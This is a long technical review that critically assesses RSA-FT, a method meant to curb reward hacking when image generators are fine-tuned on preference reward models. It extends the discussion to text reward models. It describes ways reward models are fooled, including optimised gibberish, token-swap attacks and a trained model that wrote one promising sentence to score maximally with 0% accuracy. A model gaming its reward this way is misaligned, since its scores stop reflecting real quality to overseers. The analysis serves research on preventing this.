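The effect of a given ρ also depends on resolution. HPSv2 shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels before scoring it, so each pixel it scores is roughly an average of five original pixels at 512 by 512 and of 21 at 1024 by 1024. At the larger size, each original pixel has a quarter as much influence but there are four times as many of them, so the gradient norm is half as large and ρ has to double to keep the predicted drop the same. In general, ρ should grow in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels, which also keeps the typical change to each pixel value constant. Kim and Sim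 tested the radius at 1024 by 1024 and appear to have used 0.01 at both sizes. If so, the sample perturbation was effectively twice as strong in their Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs, at 512 by 512.

### Fixing the predicted change instead of the distance

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, turn the usual choice around for perturbations to a classifier's parameters. Their method, Loss-Equated SAM (LE-SAM), fixes how much the loss should rise and works out how far to move. With a chosen budget σ, the radius at each step is

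ρ = σ/(‖g‖ + ϱ)

where g is now the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and ϱ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The straight-slope estimate of the rise in loss is then almost exactly σ at every step, and no shorter move has the same predicted rise.

Wang and colleagues' motivation is that the flatness of a minimum depends on curvature, but ordinary SAM mostly penalises the size of the gradient until late in training. They argue that a fixed budget makes the first-order rise constant, so its gradient is zero and only the curvature term influences training.

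That argument works if the perturbation can vary with the parameters during differentiation. LE-SAM, like SAM, holds it fixed, and the gradient at the perturbed parameters is then approximately

g + σHg/‖g‖²

This is the gradient of the sum of the loss and σ log‖g‖. So LE-SAM still penalises large gradients, but the change in the penalty depends on the proportional change in the gradient norm. Cutting the norm from 2 to 1 lowers the penalty by the same amount as cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1. With a fixed radius, the first cut lowers the penalty ten times as much as the second.

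LE-SAM did well in Wang and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 80.17% with SAM to 81.51%, and two larger networks improved by about as much. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller, from 89.34% to 89.65%, when they fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier, which is closer to how RSA-FT uses SAM. The ResNet-18 comparison may overstate LE-SAM's advantage, because Chen and Zhou reached 80.93% with ordinary SAM on the same network and data. Wang and colleagues also report stable accuracy as σ varied from 0.3 to 0.5, a much narrower range than the hundredfold one in the RSA-FT test.

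A fixed budget makes the radius change during training. In one run, the radius started large, shrank as the gradients grew, and rose again near the end as the gradients shrank. For stability, Wang and colleagues cap the radius and reduce the budget to zero by the end of training, although they did neither for the two larger CIFAR networks. With their ResNet-18 settings, a budget of 0.35 and a cap of 0.4, the cap sets the radius whenever the gradient norm is below about 0.875, and LE-SAM is then the same as SAM with a fixed radius.

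Reducing the perturbation to zero late in training looks risky with a reward model, because the generated images are then furthest from the ones annotators compared. Introducing the perturbation late might be safer. Wang and colleagues found that switching from ordinary training to SAM at epoch 160 of 200 gave nearly the same accuracy as using SAM throughout. Switching late could also save computation when training a generator, but only if the generator hadn't started exploiting the reward model before the switch.

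### A fixed drop for generated images

The same idea would be easy to apply to RSA-FT. A developer would choose a drop in reward σ, such as a tenth of an HPSv2 point, and set ρ = σ/‖g‖ for each image. This setting would mean the same thing at any resolution or pixel scale, which would remove most of the ambiguity about what 0.01 refers to, but it would depend on the scale of the reward.

The table compares this rule with a fixed radius and with the unnormalised step δ = −cg. The constants (c = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and σ = 0.001) make all three agree at a gradient norm of 0.1:

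| What stays fixed | Penalty in the update | Step at ‖g‖ = 0.01 | Step at ‖g‖ = 0.1 | Step at ‖g‖ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the gradient, c | ½c‖g‖² | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Distance, ρ | ρ‖g‖ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Predicted drop, σ | σ log‖g‖ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Where the gradient g is small, lowering the reward by a fixed amount σ requires a long step, and the linear approximation is already least accurate there. The ratio that limits the error becomes βσ/‖g‖², so it grows a hundredfold if the gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size, compared with tenfold under a fixed radius.

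On the hill with r = −½(x₁² + 10x₂²), a budget of 0.141 gives a radius of 0.1 at the point (1, 0.1), the same as before, but a radius of 14 at (0.01, 0), close to the peak. The step from there should lower the reward by 0.141 but lowers it by 100. The gradient at the perturbed point is so large that an update with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the sample past the peak, to about (−0.13, 0). A cap on the radius would prevent this, and training that pushes images towards reward maxima would probably need one.

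Where the reward is steep, the step becomes very short, and a cap doesn't prevent this. On the narrow false spike from the three-bump example, a budget of 0.3 gives a radius of 0.01, so a sample halfway up the spike stays on it after perturbation, and training keeps pushing the sample higher. The rule is a poor fit for RSA-FT because it takes the shortest steps on steep, isolated peaks, which are the errors RSA-FT is meant to catch.

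A developer could avoid this by setting one radius for all images, equal to the budget σ divided by the average gradient norm over a batch or over recent batches. The radius would still adjust to the resolution and pixel scale, and steep images would still lose more reward than flat ones. The radius would also grow if the average gradient norm shrank during training, so the cap would still be necessary.

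## What have experiments on image generators shown?

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from one paper by Kim and Sim. They found that other preference scores tended to be lower when reward sharpness was higher. RSA-FT also beat ordinary fine-tuning on every score they reported for four image generators. It is less clear that the scores rose because the generators exploited the reward model less.

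### Sharpness and preference scores during training

To test whether a steep reward is a sign of error, Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and measured reward sharpness throughout the run. For each measurement, they scored a set of images, perturbed each image by one step, scored it again and averaged the drops. They used PickScore and ImageReward as proxies for the true reward.

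The Pearson correlation with sharpness was −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship in which one quantity falls as the other rises. Squaring the correlations shows that a linear fit to sharpness would account for 64% of the variation for PickScore and 45% for ImageReward.

The trouble is that training time could produce the same numbers. A training run changes many things at once, and anything that rises steadily during the run will correlate negatively with anything that falls steadily. Write S for sharpness, P for PickScore and T for the training step. The correlation between S and P that remains after removing each one's linear trend over time is

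(r_SP − r_ST · r_PT) / √((1 − r_ST²)(1 − r_PT²))

Suppose sharpness has a correlation of 0.90 with the training step and PickScore has one of −0.89. The product of these is −0.801, so controlling for the training step leaves almost no correlation between sharpness and PickScore, and the shared trend explains almost all of the result. If the correlations with the training step are only 0.5 and −0.5, the remaining correlation is −0.74 and most of the relationship survives. Kim and Sim do not report either measure's correlation with the training step.

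The direction in which the scores moved also can't be determined from the negative sign of the correlation. Kim and Sim describe a DRaFT run in which HPSv2.1 rose while the other scores got worse. But in their results tables, DRaFT without perturbation had higher PickScore and ImageReward than the original model on the HPSv2 test prompts. If sharpness fell while the other scores rose, the correlation would be just as negative but have little to do with reward hacking.

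A better test would compare images generated for the same prompt at the same point in training, and ask whether people think the steeper ones look worse. This would also be closer to how RSA-FT works, because its penalty favours flatter images over steeper ones at every update. It would also help to measure sharpness during RSA-FT training. Kim and Sim report that RSA-FT achieves higher scores, but not whether it lowers sharpness as intended.

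### Sample perturbation on its own

The most informative experiment for this technique is an ablation, which switches parts of a method on and off. Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each of the four direct reward methods, using HPSv2 as the training reward. For each method, they compared perturbing nothing, only the sample, only the generator's parameters, or both. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 23.57 on HPSv2.1, 20.55 on PickScore and −0.069 on ImageReward.

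| Method | Perturbation | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | None | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| | Sample | 27.30 | 20.82 | 0.182 |
| | Parameters | 27.83 | 20.78 | 0.157 |
| | Both | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | None | 25.12 | 20.35 | 0.032 |
| | Sample | 30.98 | 21.22 | 0.453 |
| | Parameters | 31.56 | 21.43 | 0.511 |
| | Both | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | None | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
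| | Sample | 35.67 | 22.01 | 0.868 |
| | Parameters | 35.77 | 22.01 | 0.882 |
| | Both | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.932 |
| DRTune | None | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.842 |
| | Sample | 35.09 | 21.83 | 0.878 |
| | Parameters | 34.81 | 21.83 | 0.853 |
| | Both | 35.57 | 21.92 | 0.903 |

Perturbing only the sample raised 11 of the 12 scores. The exception is DRTune's PickScore, which fell from 21.91 to 21.83. Perturbing only the parameters lowered both that score and DRTune's HPSv2.1 score, so Kim and Sim's statement that each component improves every metric isn't quite right. DRTune's 0.08 drop in PickScore and ReFL's 0.05 gain from sample perturbation may both be noise, since two runs in the radius test that should have been almost identical differed by 0.06.

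Kim and Sim also describe a clear synergy between the two perturbations. On HPSv2.1, this holds for DRTune, where the separate effects add up to 0.04 but using both gained 0.64. For DRaFT, the separate gains simply add up. For ReFL and AlignProp, using both gained much less than the sum, as expected if both perturbations were fixing the same problem. AlignProp gained 5.86 from the sample perturbation, 6.44 from the parameter perturbation and 6.90 from both.

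### Why did AlignProp gain so much?

In the ablation, AlignProp's gain from sample perturbation on HPSv2.1 was more than eight times the next largest, but it also had the most room to improve. Without perturbation, it finished only 1.55 points above the original model, while ReFL and DRTune finished more than 11 points above it. AlignProp often sends the gradient through a long stretch of the denoising chain, where Clark and colleagues found that gradients tend to explode, so the unperturbed run may have had difficulty optimising the reward at all.

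If RSA-FT made AlignProp less prone to reward hacking, its other scores should be unusually good for the level of HPSv2.1 it reached. A straight line from the original model's scores to those of unperturbed ReFL gives a rough estimate of what ordinary fine-tuning would achieve at each level of reward. AlignProp with both perturbations reached an HPSv2.1 score of 32.02, where the line gives a PickScore of 21.60 and an ImageReward of 0.57. Its actual scores were close to these, at 21.53 and 0.53. The comparison is weak evidence because it mixes two algorithms, but it suggests that the perturbation helped AlignProp increase its reward and gives no sign that it reduced reward hacking.

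If the radius of 0.01 is a Euclidean distance over pixel values from 0 to 1, the perturbation changes each value in a 512 by 512 image by about 1/350 of the smallest step in an 8-bit file. It's surprising that such a small change could raise the score by almost six points. Training through many denoising steps may be unstable enough to amplify tiny differences, in which case a second unperturbed run might also end with a quite different score. Kim and Sim report one run per setting, so the ablation can't rule this out.

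On DrawBench, a separate set of prompts, the full method raised AlignProp's HPSv2.1 score by 4.47 points, to 29.59. It raised DRTune's HPSv2.1 score by 0.53 and its PickScore by 0.18, compared with a PickScore gain of 0.01 on the HPSv2 test prompts. Kim and Sim say that DRaFT and AlignProp without perturbation raised HPSv2.1 while lowering the other rewards, which they interpret as mild reward hacking. Their tables show a drop only in PickScore, and for DRaFT only on DrawBench. ImageReward rose in every case.

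### Larger generators

Kim and Sim then applied the full method to three larger generators, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, using ReFL and DRTune. The SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 results below are for the HPSv2 test prompts. Kim and Sim don't say which prompts they used for FLUX.

| Generator | Score | Original | ReFL | ReFL with RSA-FT | DRTune | DRTune with RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
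| SDXL | HPSv2.1 | 28.92 | 31.21 | 32.66 | 32.36 | 33.74 |
| | PickScore | 22.56 | 22.66 | 23.08 | 22.78 | 22.94 |
| | ImageReward | 0.921 | 1.039 | 1.111 | 1.095 | 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | HPSv2.1 | 30.48 | 31.22 | 31.43 | 31.31 | 31.86 |
| | PickScore | 22.40 | 22.37 | 22.41 | 22.33 | 22.41 |
| | ImageReward | 1.123 | 1.151 | 1.168 | 1.162 | 1.212 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | 29.76 | 30.16 | 30.32 | 29.99 | 30.25 |
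| | PickScore | 22.51 | 22.57 | 22.64 | 22.59 | 22.67 |
| | ImageReward | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.961 |

The results on Stable Diffusion 3 fit the pattern expected from a defence against reward hacking. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the training reward but slightly lowered PickScore, while RSA-FT raised the training reward further and returned PickScore to its original level. However, the PickScore changes were tiny, at most 0.08 points.

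Fine-tuning also had much less effect on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, raising HPSv2.1 by less than one point, compared with more than 11 points in the best Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs used 80,000 images (2,500 updates of 32 images each), while runs on the larger generators used 8,000 (2,000 updates of four). After so little training, there may not have been much reward hacking to prevent.

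The method also worked when training combined several rewards. Kim and Sim added PickScore to HPSv2, and then added a third model that scores general aesthetic quality. PickScore is no longer an outside check in these runs, which leaves ImageReward:

| Training rewards | Method | ImageReward without RSA-FT | ImageReward with RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 and PickScore | ReFL | 1.197 | 1.207 |
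| | DRTune | 1.217 | 1.259 |
| HPSv2, PickScore and aesthetics | ReFL | 1.198 | 1.226 |
| | DRTune | 1.192 | 1.268 |

These experiments contain 14 pairs of runs, each with one run using the full method and one without it. RSA-FT scored higher in every pair, on all three measures and on both sets of prompts where Kim and Sim used both. If the method made no difference, the probability of it winning all 14 pairs on a single measure would be about 1 in 16,000. Any one gain could be luck, but luck is a poor explanation for the whole pattern. The comparisons could still systematically favor RSA-FT, for example because Kim and Sim tuned the radius for their own method but left the other methods at their published settings.

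There is much less evidence on sample perturbation alone. It comes from five pairs, four in the ablation and one on Stable Diffusion 3 in the radius test. HPSv2.1 rose in all five pairs, and PickScore rose in four.

### Distance from the original model's images

Kim and Sim also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the generator's output from the original model's. They used two standard distances, FID and KID, which compare sets of images by the features that a pretrained image network extracts. Lower values mean more similar sets.

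| Method | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 76.36 | 0.0513 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 48.70 | 0.0006 |
| DRTune | 88.82 | 0.0074 |
| DRTune with RSA-FT | 92.92 | 0.0099 |

RSA-FT cut ReFL's FID by 36% but raised DRTune's FID by 5% and its KID by about a third. Kim and Sim summarise this as a distance comparable to or lower than the baseline's. Oddly, the ReFL baseline has a lower FID than the DRTune baseline but a KID seven times as high. That can happen, but a misplaced decimal point in ReFL's KID would also explain it.

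DRTune's scores improved with RSA-FT even though its images moved slightly further from the original generator's, which suggests that RSA-FT does not work mainly by keeping the generator close to its starting point. The distance was measured to address the concern that RSA-FT might make the generator more biased. It is a weak test of that, because a generator could stay close to the original on average while drawing fewer kinds of people.

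### The preference study

Seventeen people compared images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, each fine-tuned by ReFL or DRTune, with and without RSA-FT. Across the four combinations of model and fine-tuning method, they judged the RSA-FT image better looking in 57.2% to 65.4% of comparisons and a better match to the prompt in 56.9% to 67.9%.

All eight results favour RSA-FT, and they are the only evidence that doesn't depend on a reward model. But the paper doesn't give the number of comparisons or a margin of error. It would take about 200 independent votes to distinguish a 57% result from an even split at the usual 95% level, and votes by the same person or on the same pair of images aren't fully independent. Kim and Sim say the study is too small for definitive conclusions.

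People compared images from the full method, RSA-FT, with images from ordinary fine-tuning, so their votes don't show the separate effects of perturbing the samples and perturbing the parameters. They also didn't compare either version with the original generator. RSA-FT could therefore win even if fine-tuning on HPSv2 made the images worse, as long as RSA-FT made them worse by less.

Kim and Sim add that RSA-FT produced fewer cases of distorted text and malformed bodies, but they show example images instead of counts, which would have been better evidence. Some faults can be counted automatically. Ban and colleagues, for instance, built a test that checks a single image for garbled text the prompt didn't request.

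### Mistakes in the printed results

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent with each other in both the conference version and the longer version with supplementary material. Most of these inconsistencies look like copying errors, and readers can usually guess what happened from the underlying scores.

The most visible discrepancy concerns DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its ImageReward with RSA-FT is 1.452 in the main table but 0.903 in the ablation and in the text. The lower figure is almost certainly right. The gain from 0.842 to 0.903 is 0.061, but the main table prints it as 0.61, ten times too large. Adding 0.61 to 0.842 gives exactly 1.452, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point and then calculated the score from the wrong gain. The DrawBench row has the same error, with a gain of 0.063 printed as 0.63.

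ReFL's ImageReward score also differs between the main table (0.903) and the ablation (0.932). The main table lists a gain of 0.136, which fits 0.932 much better than 0.903, so DRTune's score of 0.903 may have been entered in ReFL's row by mistake. AlignProp's unperturbed HPSv2.1 score is 24.93 in one table and 25.12 in the other, a small difference compared with its gain of about seven points.

For Stable Diffusion 3, the scores themselves look plausible but the printed gains on HPSv2.1 are far too large:

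| Prompts | Method | Printed gain | Gain calculated from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | ReFL | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| DrawBench | DRTune | 1.54 | 0.41 |
| HPSv2 test set | ReFL | 1.45 | 0.21 |
| HPSv2 test set | DRTune | 1.38 | 0.55 |

All four printed gains match those in the SDXL table, as do the four on ImageReward. The true average gain on HPSv2.1 is 0.38, compared with the printed 1.31. None of the corrections turns a gain into a loss, but they make the method look less effective on newer generators than the printed gains suggest.

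### Do the scorers share the same biases?

Kim and Sim acknowledge that PickScore and ImageReward are useful checks only if their weaknesses differ from those of HPSv2. If all three overrate the same kind of image, a generator that exploits HPSv2 can also score higher on the other two.

The three models have similar base networks and training data. *HPSv3* reports that HPSv2 and PickScore both build on CLIP, and that ImageReward builds on a similar network, BLIP. Their developers tuned them mainly on images from Stable Diffusion and its variants. All three do worse on a newer set of comparisons that includes images from Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. On that set, HPSv2 picked the image people preferred in 65.3% of cases, PickScore in 65.6% and ImageReward in 58.6%, where guessing would get 50%.

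Averages over many images are more reliable than single comparisons. *HPSv3* ranked 11 generators by average score and found a rank correlation with human rankings of 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward. But those generators ranged from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to FLUX, and telling them apart is much easier than detecting a difference of 0.04 in PickScore between two versions of the same generator.

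Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test of shared bias in *Follow-Your-Preference++*. They studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. For each picture, they generated 16 candidates, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the generator to prefer the best. They did this with each of nine reward models, then scored every trained generator with all nine and with GPT-4, a general-purpose model, as a separate judge.

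When HPSv2 picked the pairs, larger amounts of training data kept raising the scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic model, but GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages. Kim and Sim also used HPSv2 as the training reward and PickScore and ImageReward as outside scorers, though with a different training method and task. GPT-4's ratings can be wrong, but the result shows that gains on PickScore and ImageReward don't rule out reward hacking.

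Yuan and colleagues also found that HPSv2 tends to favour bright lighting, busy compositions and vivid colours, while PickScore leans towards dimmer, simpler and more muted pictures. They traced this difference to the training data by having GPT-4 rate 1,000 pairs from each dataset. The preferred images scored 4.1 points higher for colour than the rejected ones in HPSv2's data, but 0.2 points lower in PickScore's. When one generator was trained on PickScore's choices, its HPSv2 score fell from 27.51 to 27.32.

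PickScore is therefore a fairly good check on oversaturation, the fault that Hong and colleagues saw when they trained on HPSv2. If RSA-FT had merely made images more vivid, PickScore should not have risen. It rose in all 14 pairs of runs, which supports the method, although for DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it rose by only 0.01 on the HPSv2 test prompts.

Other faults would escape all three. Hong and colleagues describe structural defects, such as extra limbs, as a universal blind spot of the rewards they examined. HPSv2 and ImageReward also share a demographic bias. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports an experiment that optimised individual images directly against each of several reward models. Both ImageReward and the HPS model turned images of diverse people into images of White people. A generator that drifted this way under HPSv2 training could therefore also score higher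 on ImageReward.

Reward models with different designs can still share the same weaknesses. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compares a reward model built on an image generator's own network with one built on a vision-language model. Training on either eventually produced stiff, front-facing subjects and invented detail, and the faults became visible at a similar stage, around step 1,020. Newer preference scorers such as HPSv3 can also be exploited. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows a generator reaching a high HPSv3 score with attractive images that ignored details of the prompt.

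Outside checks work better when they measure something the reward model doesn't. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) evaluates generators with GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects appear, along with two newer preference models and human judgements of text accuracy and visual quality. Those judgements came from a single annotator, who was one of the paper's authors. Kim and Sim's human evaluation had 17 people, but they used no object-based test or newer preference model.

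### How much does a small gain mean?

Many of the gains from RSA-FT are a few hundredths of a PickScore point or a few tenths of an HPSv2.1 point. Differences this small are weak evidence of which images people will prefer. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), two training methods had PickScores of 22.82 and 22.78, yet the newer one had a 70% win rate on image quality.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) points out that HPSv2.1 gives extremely similar scores to different images from the same prompt. A gain of half a point could therefore be large compared with the usual spread for one prompt. But the paper also argues that training which magnifies these small differences ends up optimizing for spurious ones, so the score keeps rising while the images deteriorate. A higher score alone doesn't show whether an image is better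 or has picked up a faint pattern that raises the score.

### Missing controls

The most useful missing experiment would replace the worst-case perturbation with random noise of the same length. To first order, random noise changes the reward gradient in random directions that cancel out over many updates, so a run with noise of length 0.01 should match an unperturbed run. If it did, and the worst-case perturbation still improved the score, that would show that the direction of the step matters. If the noise run also gained several points, the ablation's results must have another cause, such as instability or a difference in the code. Kim and Sim mention averaging over Gaussian noise as a possible alternative but didn't test it.

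Repeated runs with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary by chance. This matters most for AlignProp, whose gain is large but might reflect one bad baseline run, and for the many gains under 0.1 on PickScore.

A fair comparison would also hold the training reward constant. In most of Kim and Sim's comparisons, the perturbed generator has higher HPSv2.1 and outside scores, which could mean either less exploitation or more effective training. *Explore or Converge?* trains every method until its aesthetic score is close to 6.0 and then compares the other scores. It repeats this at several reward levels to test whether a method still performs well as training continues. Kim and Sim could do the same by saving each generator at several points and comparing those with equal HPSv2.1 scores.

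Matched rewards would matter even more for a comparison with a KL penalty, a common safeguard that penalises the generator for drifting from its original distribution of images. Kim and Sim didn't include one. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that such a penalty mainly slows training. Runs with and without it showed similar hacking when they reached similar rewards. After a fixed number of updates, the penalised run would have looked safer only because its reward had risen less. Slower training doesn't fit RSA-FT, whose generators usually finished with higher training rewards than the baselines, but without a KL run nobody knows whether a simpler safeguard would have done as well.

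The comparisons also don't equalise computation. The full method runs the generator about twice per update, but according to the supplement, each generator is trained for the same number of updates with or without it. Doubling the baseline's training, as Foret and colleagues did for SAM, would show whether the extra computation explains part of the gain, although longer training might make the baseline worse if it is already exploiting the reward. Kim and Sim also report, without giving figures, that sharpness measured with one step tracks generalisation better than sharpness measured with several. They don't report training a generator with multi-step perturbation, so it is unclear whether a more accurate approximation of the worst case would help or hurt training.

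### Replications

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or criticism of RSA-FT, or used it in later work. That isn't unusual for a paper published the same year, but it means the results rest on one team's runs. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 experiments would be the natural ones to repeat first. Each took 2,500 updates on two H100 processors, so a university laboratory could probably repeat the AlignProp comparison with several seeds and a random-noise control.

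## Can it be applied to text, or to rewards without a gradient?

RSA-FT needs samples that can change by small amounts and a gradient that shows which change lowers the score. Image reward models meet both requirements. Text doesn't allow small changes, and some rewards have no gradient. A method that solves one of these problems may not solve the other.

### Distance between texts

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Nothing lies between one token and another, so moving a sentence a distance of 0.01 down the reward gradient doesn't produce another sentence.

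The number of changed tokens can serve as a distance between two texts, but it is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. Rephrasing a solution can change many of its words, but it lowered the average score by only 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing a few numbers in the question while keeping the old solution lowered the score by 0.85 and 0.45. Those drops were correct, because a solution about walking 3 miles doesn't answer a question about walking 8 miles.

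A worst-case reward based on token counts would treat a drop in reward after a small edit as a sign of error, even when the edit makes the answer wrong. Suppose an accurate reward model gives 1 to correct numerical answers and 0 to wrong ones. Changing one digit makes any correct answer wrong, so the worst-case reward within one token change is 0 for every answer and provides no training signal.

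The proof by Ackermann and colleagues assumes that the true reward changes slowly with the distance between replies. They suggest measuring that distance in the hidden space of the language model being trained (the numbers it computes internally), because replies with similar meanings might lie close together there. For the proof to apply, adding a "not" that reverses an answer would have to move the reply far in that space. Their training method works on the parameters, so it doesn't need a distance between replies.

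Another option is to treat two texts as neighbours if they mean the same thing. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model against a process reward model and raised its average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. When they rephrased the trained model's solutions, the average fell to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. This is a form of reward sharpness, measured with one rewrite instead of the worst one. The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, even though the trained model never solved more than about 4% of its training problems, so this test would detect only part of the reward hacking.

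### Perturbing embeddings

A reward model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. These numbers are continuous, so the one-step formula works on them unchanged. The linear estimate has the same error limit as it does for images, ½βρ², where β now describes curvature in the embedding space.

The perturbed embeddings usually don't match any sequence of tokens, so nobody can read the result and it has no true reward. A steep drop in r therefore no longer proves that r is wrong, because proving that requires comparing r with people's preferences both before and after the perturbation.

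Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, used bounded embedding perturbations to train models that answer questions about images. They perturbed the instructions in the prompt and left the answer alone, so their method tests whether the generator copes with rewording, not whether the reward overrates its answers. They also found little evidence that the perturbation itself helped. With their other changes in place, adding it moved the average accuracy change under unfamiliar prompt templates from 0.0 to +0.6 points, and they consider differences within 1.5 points inconclusive. (*RRPO* (2025) perturbs embeddings with a one-step formula too, but does so to retrain a speech reward model.)

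A developer might prefer to perturb a later layer, where the numbers may reflect meaning more than wording. At the last layer, however, the method stops working. Many reward models for text end with

r = w·h + b

where h is a list of features computed from the reply, and w and b are fixed after training. The gradient with respect to h is w for every reply, so the worst-case reward is exactly r − ρ‖w‖. The linear estimate has no error at all, but every reply loses the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reach an equivalent result. The feature perturbation needed to push a reply from above average to below average depends only on how far its score is from the average.

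### Ranking token swaps

The alternative is to replace tokens with other real tokens. If e is the embedding of the current token, e′ that of a candidate and g the reward gradient at that position, the swap changes the reward by approximately

(e′ − e)·g

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) credits this approach to HotFlip (2018). One backward pass gives g at every position, which is enough to rank every possible swap without scoring any of them. A 200-token reply with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 20 million possible swaps.

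The estimate is much rougher than for a small embedding perturbation because the distance between two tokens is fixed. If that distance is ten times the radius at which the linear estimate works well, the error bound is 100 times as large as it is at that radius. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) calls the approximation imperfect and uses it only to pick 50 candidates, which it then evaluates directly. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) also uses a shortlist of 50.

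Scoring 50 candidate replacements at each of 200 positions would take 10,000 evaluations for one reply, whereas an image needs only one evaluation after the gradient step. The ranking also ignores meaning, so the swap that lowers the score most may make a good answer wrong. Allowing only synonyms would help, but would require a way to judge which words are synonyms in that context.

### Optimised inputs and gibberish

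Tiwari and colleagues also searched for additions that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, a single optimised embedding that matched no real token raised the average score substantially. Adding 100 real tokens raised the average on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The same kind of addition had little effect on two models with 7 billion parameters. It raised one model's average from 0.320 to 0.377 and lowered the other's from 0.287 to 0.245. Each average covers only eight solutions.

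Resistance to this search didn't prevent reward hacking. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a language model against the second of those 7-billion-parameter models, the language model learned to write one sentence promising to solve the problem and then stop. It received the maximum score but had an accuracy of 0%.

They describe the high-scoring regions as wide. For the smallest reward model, the volume under the reward surface around the optimised tokens was 2.2 times that around random tokens. A taller peak also has more volume, so this doesn't show that the regions are wide. If the regions are wide, a small perturbation would barely lower the score, as with the false broad hill in the one-dimensional example.

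Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, looked much further from normal answers. They trained language models to find text that a person would recognise as meaningless but a reward model would score highly. Their main target had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models:

| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answers written by GPT-5 | 17.48 |
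| Random tokens | −3.42 |
| Optimised gibberish, first version | 33.64 |
| Optimised gibberish, second version | 43.78 |

Random tokens scored low, so the reward model doesn't favour nonsense in general. The search used only the reward model's scores, which is further evidence that reward hacking doesn't require the reward's gradient.

For a typical piece of the second kind of gibberish to rank below a typical GPT-5 answer, its score would have to fall 26 points further within the radius than the answer's score does. A small change to gibberish gives more gibberish, so the search never compares it with a sensible answer. Its score could still fall sharply if the pattern were fragile. In the first version, cutting the last 256 of 2,048 tokens lowered the average score from above 30 to about 7. But that removes an eighth of the text, and an edit that large would damage many good answers too.

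Zhang and colleagues deliberately searched outside ordinary language and switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, so a normal training run might never produce such text.

### Policy gradients with a differentiable reward

A reward model can have a gradient even if the training method doesn't use it. Policy-gradient methods, a form of reinforcement learning, generate several outputs for each prompt, score them, and make the above-average ones more likely. For Flow-GRPO, a version for image generators, *CANDOR* (2026) gives the training signal for each image, called its advantage, as

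A = (r(x) − group average) / (standard deviation over the batch + 0.0001)

where the group is the set of images for one prompt. A developer can compute δ from the reward gradient as before and use r(x + δ) in place of r(x) throughout. The extra computation is the same as in direct reward fine-tuning.

A policy gradient avoids some problems with direct reward fine-tuning. It needs only a score for each image and never differentiates that score, so ties between perturbations do no harm, and we don't have to decide whether to hold δ fixed. A misleading gradient at the perturbed image can't spoil the update either. A multi-step search should therefore be more useful than in direct fine-tuning, because finding a lower minimum makes the worst-case score more accurate.

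The perturbation has an effect only if some images in a group lose more than others. Here is a hypothetical group of four:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Difference from average | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Drop under perturbation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Difference from new average | −0.0075 | +0.0025 | +0.0125 | −0.0075 |

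Ordinary training makes image 4 more likely, but training on the worst-case reward makes it less likely. The worst-case reward also reduces the spread of the scores by more than half. If this happened across the batch, dividing by the standard deviation would more than double the remaining differences and any errors in the one-step estimate.

Kim and Sim leave this kind of training to future work, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a test of it.

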